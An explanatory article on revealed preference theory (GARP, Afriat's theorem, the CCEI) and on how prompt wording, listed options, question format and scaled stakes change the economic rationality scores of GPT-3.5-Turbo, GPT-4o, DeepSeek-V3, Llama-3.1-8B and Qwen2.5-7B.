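# How prompts, personas and framing change language models' economic rationality scores

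## What do GARP and the CCEI measure, and how is a language model tested?

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what a chooser prefers from what it picks when other options were affordable. The theory's tests check whether a series of choices could have come from one stable ranking of the options, whatever that ranking is. Economists commonly turn the result into a score between 0 and 1, and have applied such tests to shoppers, laboratory volunteers, children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported the first test of a large language model. The model scored higher than the people who answered the same questions.

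Researchers have since repeated the test with other models and with altered prompts. They have worded the prices differently, told the model to answer as an elderly person or a mathematician, offered a list of options instead of letting it answer freely, and asked all the questions at once. Some of these changes lowered some models' scores considerably, and others made no measurable difference. Researchers therefore have to test how much a rationality score depends on the way the questions are asked, because this affects what they can conclude about the model from its score.

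Here, "rationality" means only consistency of choice. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, which applied the same kind of test to a worm, calls this "technical rationality" and separates it from psychological rationality, which concerns logical reasoning. An animal or a program can choose consistently without reasoning logically. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) recommends these tests for language models because they need no answer key, only the model's responses to invented choice problems. He adds that a perfectly coherent model may still be pursuing a terrible objective.

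### Revealed preference and GARP

The data for a test are a series of purchases. On occasion t the chooser faces a list of prices, pₜ, and buys a bundle, xₜ, which is a list of quantities. The cost of the bundle, written pₜ·xₜ, is each quantity times its price, added up. Now take a second bundle, xₛ, which the same chooser bought on another occasion. If xₛ would have cost no more than xₜ at the prices of occasion t, so that

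pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ,

then the chooser could have had xₛ and took xₜ instead. The purchase directly reveals that xₜ is at least as good as xₛ in the chooser's eyes. If xₛ would have cost strictly less, the revealed preference is strict, since the chooser could have bought xₛ and had money left over for more of something.

Revealed preferences can also be indirect. If one purchase reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ, and another reveals a preference for xₛ over xᵣ, then together they reveal a preference for xₜ over xᵣ, even if the chooser never had the chance to choose between xₜ and xᵣ. Economists write xₜ R xₛ when a chain of such preferences, of any length, leads from xₜ to xₛ.

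The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids these comparisons from running in a circle:

if xₜ R xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

In words, if the purchases reveal that xₜ is at least as good as xₛ, then xₜ must not have been strictly cheaper than xₛ when the chooser bought xₛ. Otherwise the chooser paid more for a bundle that its own behaviour ranks no higher. *The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, an experiment in which women chose between combinations of cookies and milk, explains that someone who violates the axiom cannot be maximising towards any single or stable goal.

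Two purchases are enough for a violation. Suppose a chooser has 100 to spend on each of two occasions.

| | Prices | Bundle bought | Cost of that bundle | Cost of the other occasion's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion 1 | (1, 2) | (20, 40) | 20 + 80 = 100 | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| Occasion 2 | (2, 1) | (40, 20) | 80 + 20 = 100 | 40 + 40 = 80 |

On occasion 1, the chooser bought (20, 40) when it could have bought (40, 20) for 80 and kept 20, so it revealed a strict preference for (20, 40). On occasion 2, it bought (40, 20) when it could have bought (20, 40) for 80, which revealed the opposite preference. The two choices violate GARP because they contradict each other. Each time, the chooser bought more of the more expensive good. Suppose it had instead bought more of the cheaper good, choosing (40, 30) on occasion 1 and (30, 40) on occasion 2. Each bundle would have cost 110 at the other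 occasion's prices, which is over budget, so neither choice would have revealed a preference between the two bundles, and the pair would have satisfied GARP.

The studies below use only two goods, which simplifies the test further. Chen and colleagues note that with two goods, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which is stricter than GARP but applies only to pairs of purchases, is equivalent to the strong axiom, which applies to chains of any length. Longer chains need to be checked separately only when there are three or more goods.

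### Afriat's theorem

GARP would be of limited interest if it were just one symptom of inconsistency among many. Afriat's theorem, which dates from 1967 and which Varian restated in its present form in 1982, makes it the complete test. As Andrews sets it out, the following are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, one pair for each occasion and every λₜ above zero, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all s and t.
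3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function U such that, on every occasion, xₜ gives the highest value of U among all the bundles that the chooser could afford.

A utility function assigns each bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles. Concavity means, roughly, that the chooser likes mixtures at least as well as extremes. The second condition, known as the Afriat inequalities, connects the other two, and a computer can solve it. One can read uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ as the utility of one more unit of money on that occasion. The inequality then limits how much better xₛ can be than xₜ, given the difference in their cost.

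The inequalities fail in the example. On occasion 1, the chosen bundle costs 100 and the other costs 80, so u₂ − u₁ ≤ −20λ₁. Occasion 2 gives u₁ − u₂ ≤ −20λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no utility function with an ordinary shape could have produced these two purchases.

The theorem also works in the other direction. If a model's choices pass GARP, some well-behaved utility function fits all of them, so no further test of the same choices can reject utility maximisation. But many different functions may fit the same 25 choices, and passing does not guarantee that the model would follow any of them in a 26th.

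### The CCEI

GARP itself is all or nothing. A chooser who wastes a thousandth of one budget fails along with a chooser who picks at random. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in the early 1970s, measures how badly the choices fail. It works by shrinking the budgets. Take a factor e between 0 and 1, and let the purchase of xₜ reveal a preference over xₛ only if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ e · pₜ·xₜ.

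At e = 1 this is the original rule. As e falls, the other bundle must be cheaper for the comparison to count, so fewer comparisons remain and violations disappear. The CCEI is the largest e at which no violations remain, and a computer finds it by checking GARP at different values of e.

In the example, the chooser spent 100 on each bundle when the other would have cost 80. If e is above 0.8, the reduced budget is more than 80, so both strict preferences remain and contradict each other. At e = 0.8, the reduced budget is exactly 80, so neither alternative is strictly cheaper than the budget and the violation disappears, which makes the CCEI 0.8.

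Economists interpret the amount by which a CCEI falls below 1 as waste. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) describes behaviour that no utility function can fit as "leaving money on the table", because the chooser could have reached a bundle it likes better without spending more. A CCEI of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks every chosen bundle above any bundle more than 5 per cent cheaper. Following Varian, Chen and colleagues use 0.95 as a working threshold and exclude choosers below it when estimating preferences. The index has weaknesses. For example, it can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, if the violation involves an exact tie in cost. It is still the main score in both of the studies that follow.

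Besides the average CCEI, a study can report the GARP violation rate, which is the share of runs that contain at least one violation. A run is one complete set of budget tasks and yields one CCEI. If most runs contain violations but the violations are small, the violation rate is high while the average CCEI stays close to 1.

### The first test of a language model

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT in 2023. They used OpenAI's programming interface, which let them fix the model's settings and repeat the questions thousands of times.

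The researchers first instructed the model to act as "a human decision maker", to expect 25 rounds, to use its best judgment in finding "solutions that you like most", and to answer in every round. In a second message, they explained that the decision maker has 100 points to divide between two goods, each with its own exchange rate from points into payoffs. They then asked three comprehension questions, such as what 90 points in one asset and 10 in the other would return. They asked each question 25 times and report that the model always answered correctly.

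The researchers then set 25 budget tasks. In each, one point bought M units of the first good or N units of the second. The researchers drew M and N at random between 0.1 and 1, with the larger at least 0.5, and asked for an allocation of points. For example, if M is 0.8 and N is 0.2, putting 90 points in the first good and 10 in the second returns 72 dollars and 2 dollars. The test compares payoffs rather than points, so the bundle is (72, 2). The prices are 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, and total spending is 90 + 10 = 100 points.

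The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, which makes the answers nearly deterministic. They sent the 25 questions "continuously, without interruption". Two of them later co-wrote a review of such experiments that classifies this as single-turn questioning, meaning that one prompt contains all the tasks.

The exercise had four domains, which differ in what the two goods stand for:

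- **Risk:** two assets, of which only one pays out, each with a 50 per cent chance.
- **Time:** a payment today and a payment one month later.
- **Social choice:** money for the decision maker and money for a randomly matched stranger.
- **Food:** kilograms of meat and kilograms of tomatoes.

With 100 runs in each domain, the baseline came to 10,000 decisions.

For comparison, 347 people from a representative American sample did the same tasks online in July 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the baseline, a version with reworded prices, or a version with a list of options, with more than 110 people in each group. Every participant received $6, and one in 30 also received a bonus based on a randomly drawn decision, except in the food domain, where the choices were hypothetical. The human averages quoted here come from the baseline group.

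GPT-3.5-Turbo's average CCEI was 0.998 for risk, 0.997 for time, 0.997 for social choice and 0.999 for food. People averaged 0.980, 0.985, 0.967 and 0.963, in the same order. The model violated GARP in 5, 11, 19 and 8 of its 100 runs in each domain. Social choice shows how the two measures can differ. Nearly one run in five failed GARP, but the average CCEI was still 0.997, so the failing runs must have averaged about 0.98, which means their violations were small on average.

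The gap between the model and people looks small in the averages but much larger in the pass rates. Figures in the paper's appendix imply that about 61 per cent of people passed GARP in the risk tasks, 79 per cent in the time tasks, 52 per cent in social choice and 44 per cent in food. Random allocations violated GARP 99.9 per cent of the time, so the budgets made it hard to pass by chance.

A chooser could also get a high score by clustering its choices in one corner of the budget. To check for this, Chen and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the ratio of the two quantities and the ratio of the two prices. The correlation is −1 when the chooser always takes relatively less of a good as its relative price rises. GPT-3.5-Turbo's averages were between −0.951 and −0.992, and the human participants' were between −0.673 and −0.826, so the model was responding to prices, and more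 consistently than the participants were.

These results may not mean that the model chose better than people. The 100 runs all come from one system at a nearly deterministic setting, whereas the human group consists of more than 110 people with different tastes and levels of attention. The task is also simple, and human scores depend heavily on the task. In the earlier experiments and field studies that the paper collects, average human CCEIs range from 0.81 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.918. When Crawford and Pless applied revealed preference methods to the barcode-level purchases of 1,664 Danish households, they found that households appeared to waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets. Their data are too different for a direct comparison, but they suggest that a task with two goods and a hundred points is an easy test for anyone.

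The 2023 study tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations old, so its results are weak evidence of how a current model would score. The study remains useful mainly for its procedure, which later researchers could repeat on other models while changing one feature at a time.

### Four models in 2025

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested two large models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. (8B and 7B mean 8 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model; DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.) Liu and Zhong, two of the economists behind the 2023 study, also worked on this one. The researchers kept the earlier study's 25 tasks, 100 points and 100 runs, but used only the risk and social domains.

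The procedure also changed in several other ways. The questioning was multi-turn, with the model receiving one budget task at a time while the earlier questions and its answers remained in its context. Each model ran at its default temperature, which was 1 for GPT-4o, 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.6 for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. The prompt included a worked example and a hypothetical payment rule, under which one of the 25 decisions would determine the payoff, and it required answers in a fixed computer-readable format. The researchers discarded invalid answers, such as those whose points did not add up to 100, and continued until they had 25 valid ones. In the baseline, only Llama produced invalid answers, and only in one run, so discarding them made little difference.

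| Chooser | Study | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chen and colleagues | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People, baseline group | Chen and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | 1.000 | – | 0.994 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Wang and colleagues | 1.000 | – | 0.999 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wang and colleagues | 0.953 | – | 0.968 | – |
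| Qwen2.5-7B | Wang and colleagues | 0.980 | – | 0.994 | – |

*Average CCEI in the baseline condition of each study. A dash marks a domain that the study left out.*

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than people in the 2023 human data in both risk and social choice. Qwen scored higher than people in social choice and about the same in risk. Llama scored lower than people in risk and about the same in social choice. Language models therefore don't all score highly, even in a setup designed to resemble a careful human experiment. The two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, also score so close to 1 that their baseline results are hard to distinguish, and only a drop under altered conditions would be informative for them.

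The two studies' scores do not show that GPT-3.5-Turbo was more rational than Llama-3.1-8B, because the studies also questioned the models differently. In the 2025 risk tasks, the instruction was to find solutions that "maximize your payoff", whereas the 2023 instruction was to find solutions "that you like most". The 2025 wording comes close to recommending that the model put all 100 points into whichever asset returns more. A model that followed this rule would pass GARP every time, because the rule maximises the sum of the two payoffs, and the model would only need to see which of two numbers is larger. An average CCEI does not show whether any of the four models did this.

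### What counts as the setup

The setup is everything about the questioning except the model and the budgets. It includes the wording of the prices and instructions, the language of the prompt, the temperature, the answer format, and whether the questioning is single-turn or multi-turn. It also includes any persona, which is an identity the prompt tells the model to adopt.

For a utility maximiser, none of this should matter as long as the budgets stay the same. It chooses the affordable bundle with the highest utility U(x), which depends only on the bundle x and not on how the question is phrased. For example, "every 1 point returns 0.8 dollars" and "every 1.25 points return 1 dollar" describe the same exchange rate. Ninety points buy 72 dollars either way, so the affordable bundles are identical and the best one is the same. A utility maximiser would therefore score 1 under both wordings.

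Other changes to the setup can alter the options or the chooser's tastes. A list of 11 or 21 options leaves out most of the points on the budget line, although a maximiser should still pick the best option listed. An elderly investor persona may want less risk than a young one, so a model that plays both well should divide its points differently in each role. But GARP does not require any particular tastes. If the persona and its tastes stay the same through all 25 tasks, the choices will pass, which is why Andrews advises fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency within it.

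If a model allocates its points differently under a new prompt, it may simply be expressing different preferences, and both sets of choices can have a CCEI of 1. Different preferences can't explain a drop in the CCEI, because no single set of stable preferences fits the new choices. But the CCEI can't identify the cause of the drop, since a chooser with stable preferences who miscalculates what a point will buy can fail GARP just as a chooser without stable preferences can.

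## Does the wording of prices and instructions change the score?

Rewording the prices is the cleanest way to test whether the setup affects the score, because the chooser can still afford the same options. When Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, the model's scores fell in all four domains, and in social choice they fell to about the level of random allocation.

### The price framing experiment

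The original prompt gave the price of each good as units per point, for example that every 1 point invested in Asset A returns 0.8 dollars. The price framing condition gave it as points per unit, so that every 1.25 points return 1 dollar, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. Economists have used both wordings with human participants, though Chen and colleagues describe the second as less standard.

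The new prompt rounded prices to two decimal places, so the budgets were not quite identical. But because every price was at least 1 point per unit, rounding changed prices by at most half a per cent. This could lower a perfect chooser's CCEI by about 0.01, and the actual falls were roughly ten to thirty times larger.

| Domain | CCEI, units per point | CCEI, points per unit | Runs below 0.9, points per unit | Price correlation, units per point | Price correlation, points per unit |
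|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 34% | −0.984 | −0.053 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 48% | −0.966 | −0.116 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.698 | 88% | −0.951 | 0.267 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 49% | −0.992 | −0.499 |

*GPT-3.5-Turbo's averages under the two wordings, from Chen and colleagues.*

With prices stated as points per unit, GPT-3.5-Turbo's social choices had a CCEI of 0.698, so they were no more consistent than random ones. The appendix to the 2023 study reports how far the model's baseline CCEI exceeded that of simulated choosers who allocated their points at random on the same budgets. Subtracting that margin from the model's baseline score gives the random choosers an average of about 0.72 in every domain. In the other three domains, the points-per-unit wording reduced the model's lead over random choice by roughly a third to two-fifths.

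The last two columns give the rank correlation between relative quantities and relative prices, which was close to −1 in the baseline. A model that ignores prices usually still gets a negative correlation, so a correlation near zero is not a reliable sign that it ignored them. If it puts 50 points on each good every time, it buys less of the more expensive good, and its correlation is exactly −1. Allocating the points at random moves the correlation towards zero but does not, on average, make it positive.

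The positive correlation in social choice therefore means that GPT-3.5-Turbo responded to prices in the wrong direction. It tended to allocate more points to the person for whom a dollar cost more, so many that this person also tended to receive relatively more money. The near-zero correlations in risk and time are harder to interpret, because they could come from a weaker tendency to favor the more expensive good or from very erratic allocations. In the food tasks, the model still bought relatively more of the cheaper good, though far less reliably than before.

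People also became less consistent when they saw the reworded prices, but their decline was much smaller than the model's. Chen and colleagues pooled the four domains in a regression and estimated that the new wording lowered the average CCEI by 0.027 for people and 0.154 for the model. When the domains were analyzed separately, the human declines were statistically significant in risk and time. The price correlation rose by 0.045 for people and 0.873 for the model.

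The study's best-known result, that GPT-3.5-Turbo was "more rational than people" in 2023, reverses under an equivalent wording of the price. When the prompt gave prices as units per point, the model scored 0.024 higher than people on average. When it gave the same prices as points per unit, the model scored about 0.10 lower than people, at roughly 0.84 against 0.95.

### How wording alone can lower a score

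An invented example, not a finding of the study, shows how this can happen. Suppose a chooser always puts 75 of its 100 points on the good with the larger of the two numbers in the question. It faces two budgets, one with prices of 0.5 and 1 point per unit, and the other with those prices swapped.

When prices are given in units per point, the first budget reads "2 units of A or 1 unit of B for each point". The larger number belongs to the cheaper good, so the chooser spends 75 points on A and gets a good deal. When the same prices are given in points per unit, the budget reads "0.5 points for a unit of A, 1 point for a unit of B". The larger number now belongs to the more expensive good, so the chooser spends 75 points on B.

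| Wording | Bundle at prices (0.5, 1) | Bundle at prices (1, 0.5) | Cost of the other budget's bundle | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units per point | (150, 25) | (25, 150) | 162.5 | 1 |
| Points per unit | (50, 75) | (75, 50) | 87.5 | 0.875 |

The chooser followed the same rule in both rows, and only the sentence changed. In the first row, neither bundle was affordable at the other budget's prices, so the choices don't conflict. In the second row, each bundle would have cost only 87.5 points when the chooser bought the other one, so each choice reveals a strict preference that the other contradicts.

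How far the score falls depends on how strongly the chooser favors the good with the larger number. If it puts all 100 points on that good, its CCEI is 0.5 when prices are given in points per unit. If it puts only 60 there, its bundles are (80, 60) and (60, 80). Each costs 110 at the other budget's prices, more than the 100 points available, so the chooser scores 1 despite misreading every question. A high CCEI therefore does not prove that a chooser understood the prices.

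GPT-3.5-Turbo could do the conversion when a question required it. Before the budget tasks, Chen and colleagues asked it what 90 points at 1.25 points per dollar and 10 points at 5 points per dollar would return. It correctly divided to get 72 dollars and 2 dollars. They found that it did not misunderstand the comprehension questions in any condition.

The model's practice allocations were less steady. One comprehension question in the time domain offered 0.8 dollars per point today and 0.2 dollars per point in a month, and the study's printed sample answer allocated 75 points to today. When the same rates were written as 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, the model allocated only 40 points to today and 60 to the later payment, which would return 32 dollars now and 12 in a month. Its answer described this as "betting on the potential to earn more returns in the future". But in the reworded food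 question, it allocated 80 points to the cheaper good, and its answer correctly described that good's rate as more favourable. These are single answers, and they don't suggest a consistent misreading of the reworded rates.

The answer format may help to explain the gap between calculating and choosing. In its comprehension answers, the model wrote out the division before giving a result. In the budget tasks, the prompt allowed only the number of points for each good, so the model could not show its working. This hardly matters when prices are given in units per point, because the larger number marks the better deal. When they are given in points per unit, the model has to divide, or at least remember that the smaller number is better. Nobody appears to have tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo's score would recover if it could write out its reasoning.

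A different kind of experiment gives this explanation some support. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) put language models in the roles of a manufacturer and a retailer who trade under a pricing contract. One wording of the contract stated a price per unit and a separate fixed fee, and the other folded both into a quantity discount. Under the discount wording, some models, including GPT-3.5, set retail prices less accurately. The paper concludes that the framing did affect these models, because the new wording changed the calculation they had to do. The experiment did not measure the CCEI, but it shows that a change of wording can make models choose badly by making the arithmetic harder.

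### Did the model fall back on equal splits?

Chen and colleagues speculate about another cause. Phrases such as "50-50 split" and "equal split" are common in text about dividing things up. A model trained on such text might choose the midpoint when given an unfamiliar task, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's training data may have included fewer examples of prices stated as points per unit.

An equal split can't lower the CCEI by itself, however, if the model uses it every time. There are two versions of the rule to consider:

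- **Equal points.** A chooser who always puts 50 points on each good maximises the product of the two quantities. Its CCEI is 1 and its price correlation is −1.
- **Equal quantities.** A chooser who always buys the same amount of both goods behaves as if only the smaller of the two amounts counted. Its CCEI is also 1. Its quantity ratio never changes, so it does not respond to relative prices at all.

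Both rules follow from ordinary utility functions, so both satisfy GARP on any set of budgets. The conjecture can explain the fall only if the model used an equal split in some tasks and something else in others.

Switching between the two versions can by itself produce a violation. Suppose a chooser buys equal quantities at prices (1, 4), which gives (20, 20), and splits its points equally at prices (1.6, 3.2), which gives (31.25, 15.625). The first bundle would have cost 96 at the second prices, and the second would have cost 93.75 at the first. Both bundles were within budget each time, so the choices are inconsistent, with a CCEI of 0.96. Within the study's range of prices, this kind of switching can lower the CCEI of a pair of choices to about 0.89 at worst. That is close to the model's averages in risk, time and food but well above 0.698, so the social choices probably involved something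 more than alternating between two equal splits.

The baseline estimates suggest a related habit of dividing points in proportion to the numbers displayed, although Chen and colleagues do not go this far. They fitted a utility function to the model's choices when prices were given as units per point. In all four domains, the weight on the first good was close to 0.5 (between 0.501 and 0.512), and so was the parameter for how readily the model trades one good for the other (between 0.466 and 0.520). If both parameters are exactly 0.5, the utility function is the sum of the square roots of the two quantities, and the best allocation divides the points in proportion to the two numbers in the question. For rates of 0.8 and 0.2, that means 80 points and 20 points. A habit of copying these proportions would explain the similar estimates more simply than the model having the same tastes for risk,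 waiting, generosity and food.

The same habit has a very different effect when the prompt states prices as points per unit. The displayed numbers become 1.25 and 5, so the chooser splits its points in that proportion, putting 20 on the first good and 80 on the second, and receives 16 units of each. It buys equal quantities without aiming to, and those quantities no longer respond to prices. This fits the near-zero correlations in risk and time, but not the −0.499 in food or the 0.267 in social choice.

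A model that bought exactly equal quantities of both goods would still have a CCEI of 1, but even small errors could lower it. At prices of (1, 2) and (2, 1), a chooser who buys equal quantities gets (33.3, 33.3) both times. If it moves just over 3 points of spending from the cheaper good to the more expensive one each time, it buys (30, 35) and (35, 30), and its CCEI drops to 0.95. The same error wouldn't lower the CCEI of a chooser who started with two-thirds of its points on the cheaper good, because its two bundles are so far apart that neither is affordable at the other's prices. GPT-3.5-Turbo may therefore have made small errors under both wordings, which didn't show in the baseline score because the model responded strongly to prices there. The CCEI and the correlation can't show whether this happened, because neither separates the rule the model followed from its errors in following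 it.

### Worked examples, incentives and stakes

A supplement to Wang and colleagues' 2025 study reports how the same four models responded to three changes to the instructions, but the study did not reword the prices.

The first change removed the worked example, which showed what an allocation of 90 and 10 points would return at rates of 0.8 and 0.2. This made no significant difference in the risk tasks. In the social tasks, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B scored lower without the example, while GPT-4o scored slightly higher than its baseline of 0.994, which left little room for improvement. The example could help both by explaining the payoffs and by showing an allocation that favours the cheaper good, and removing it takes away both.

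Their second change removed the hypothetical payment rule. GPT-4o's CCEI in the risk tasks fell by 0.004, and the researchers conclude that incentives have no substantial effect. The new prompt also replaced the instruction to "maximize your payoff" with the 2023 wording, which does not push the model towards the better-paying asset. This hardly affected the scores, but the models may still have allocated their points differently.

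The third change had the largest effect. Wang and colleagues multiplied the exchange rates in the budget tasks by 10, 100 and 1,000. Qwen's scores fell as the rates rose, a result the researchers call surprising. They report no such decline for the other three models.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Baseline | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.802 |
| Social | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.968 | 0.935 |

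*Average CCEI as the exchange rates rise, from Wang and colleagues.*

All of these scores except the 0.991 are significantly lower than the baseline. Unlike rewording the prices, this change alters what the chooser can afford, but it gives a utility maximiser no reason to become inconsistent. If the chooser allocates its points as before, every price falls and every quantity rises by the same factor, so the cost comparisons in the GARP test don't change, and neither does the CCEI. If larger sums make the chooser more cautious, its allocations will change, but choices that maximise a more cautious utility function also satisfy GARP.

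The stakes themselves probably did not cause the decline. Qwen received no money in any condition, and Wang and colleagues left the worked example unscaled. In the 1,000-times condition, one point still returned 0.8 dollars in the example but hundreds of dollars in the tasks that followed. This mismatch, or the larger numbers, may have caused the decline instead. A version with a rescaled example, or with the same large numbers in a currency of low value, would help separate these explanations.

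### What is known about newer models

Searches of the preprint literature found no repeat of the price framing test on a model from 2025 or 2026. In an August 2026 review of revealed preference tests of language models, Andrews cites the 2023 study for its budget tasks but mentions no repeat of the reworded version. Chen and colleagues themselves called for more replication work in January 2025. So the only evidence for the largest wording effect on a CCEI, the fall of 0.299 in social choice, comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

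Small changes in the wording around a price still affect the choices of recent models. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), whose current version covers models from 2026, inserted the words "as much as" before the higher of two prices. This strengthened the preference of Google's Gemma 4 31B for the cheaper option in some tasks and weakened it in others. The experiment did not test for GARP violations, and a model whose choices change when a phrase is added may still choose consistently when the wording stays fixed.

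Price framing may have a smaller effect on today's large models, because converting points per unit into units per point takes a single division and many current models work through a problem before they answer. There is less reason to expect this in small models. The CCEI of Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024, fell by 0.178 in the risk tasks when the exchange rates were a thousand times larger. That is a bigger drop than the reworded prices caused for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the risk, time or food tasks.

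## Does the way choices are presented change the score?

An experimenter can change how the task is presented without changing the prices or their wording, for example by listing the possible answers or by asking all 25 questions in one prompt. Both formats lowered the scores of small models, and listing the answers also lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same in every format.

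### Listed options

In one condition of the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues offered GPT-3.5-Turbo 11 options from each budget line and asked it to name only the best one. Its average CCEI fell in all four domains.

| Domain | CCEI, free answer | CCEI, 11 options | Runs below 0.9, 11 options | Price correlation, free answer | Price correlation, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.843 | 51% | −0.984 | −0.589 |
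| Time | 0.997 | 0.908 | 32% | −0.966 | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.871 | 33% | −0.951 | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.780 | 55% | −0.992 | −0.533 |

*GPT-3.5-Turbo's averages with and without a list, from Chen and colleagues.*

Choosing from a list lowered the model's scores more than rewording the prices did in risk and food, but less in time and social choice. The human participants' scores also fell when they chose from a list, significantly in risk and time, but they fell less than the model's.

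Scores varied widely between runs. The food tasks averaged 0.780 overall, but 45 per cent of runs still scored 0.9 or higher. The other runs must therefore have averaged between about 0.60 and 0.68, below the roughly 0.72 that random allocations scored on the full budget lines.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 21 options, spaced 5 points apart. In a separate condition, discussed below, they put all 25 tasks in one prompt.

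| Model | Domain | Baseline | 21 options | All tasks in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Social | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.739 |
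| Qwen2.5-7B | Social | 0.994 | 0.916 | 0.889 |

*Average CCEI by format, from Wang and colleagues.*

The list made no significant difference to GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, though DeepSeek's drop of 0.005 in social choice was close to significant (p = 0.060). It significantly lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen in both domains. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4o has eliminated the harm done by lists, but that it persists in smaller models.

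The contrast between large and small models is sound, because all four were given the same list. The comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo is weaker, because the 2023 study used 11 options instead of 21, a temperature of 0 instead of each model's default, and a single prompt instead of a sequence of questions. Any of these could explain part of the difference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a 2026 review, describes the results of such tests generally as "prompt-, model-, version-, and domain-sensitive".

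A list of options can change a model's choices even when its CCEI stays stable. Wang and colleagues gave the same four models a set of economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, and compared their free answers with their choices from lists of 21 options. The list significantly changed 11 of the 20 average decisions and affected all four models. Some changes were unavoidable. As the responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4o set $1 as the lowest offer it would accept in all 100 baseline runs, but the list rose in steps of $5 and did not include $1.

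### The first-or-last conjecture

Chen and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for why a list makes GPT-3.5-Turbo less consistent. They suggest that "all or nothing" is a common phrase in text about choosing between options, so a model facing an unfamiliar list may tend to pick the first or last item. If the list runs in order along the budget line, as the numbering of the options suggests, those items are the corners, where all 100 points go to one good. The model did choose corners significantly more often when it had a list.

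But choosing corners does not by itself lower the CCEI. The table below shows three rules applied to two budgets, with prices (1, 2) and (2, 1).

| Rule | Bundle at (1, 2) | Bundle at (2, 1) | Cost of the other bundle at (1, 2) | Cost of the other bundle at (2, 1) | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the end with all points on good A | (100, 0) | (50, 0) | 50 | 200 | 1 |
| Always the end with the cheaper good | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | 200 | 200 | 1 |
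| Always the end with the more expensive good | (0, 50) | (50, 0) | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |

A chooser that always spends its whole budget on the same good passes GARP on any set of budgets, because it behaves as if only that good mattered. A chooser that always spends everything on whichever good is cheaper also passes. Switching between goods lowers the score only when two choices conflict, which happens if the chooser bought only A when A was more expensive and B was cheaper than when it bought only B.

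Errors of this kind can lower the score a lot. Suppose a point buys 0.8 units of A or 0.2 of B, and the chooser puts all 100 points on B. Later the rates are reversed, and it puts everything on A. It gets 20 units each time, but in the first task it could have had the 20 units of A for 25 points, so the pair has a CCEI of 0.25. A run's CCEI can be no higher than that of any pair within it, so one such pair limits the whole run to 0.25 at most. A model that chose at random between putting everything on A and everything on B would probably make errors nearly this bad in most runs of 25 tasks, and its average CCEI would be far below GPT-3.5-Turbo's lowest average, 0.780.

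The simplest form of the conjecture therefore does not fit the scores. A fixed preference for one end of the list would have left the score at 1, and random switching would have lowered it more than was observed. The scores are more consistent with a model that usually favoured the cheaper good, often buying only that good, and sometimes made serious errors. Reversing the list would show whether position caused the errors. If it did, many of the choices to buy only one good would switch to the other, while a model that followed prices would keep buying the same one.

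### GARP on a short list

A list also creates a problem for the test. GARP treats a cheaper bundle as one the chooser turned down, but a list of 11 options may not have included that bundle or anything better. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that someone with well-behaved preferences can violate GARP when choosing from such a list.

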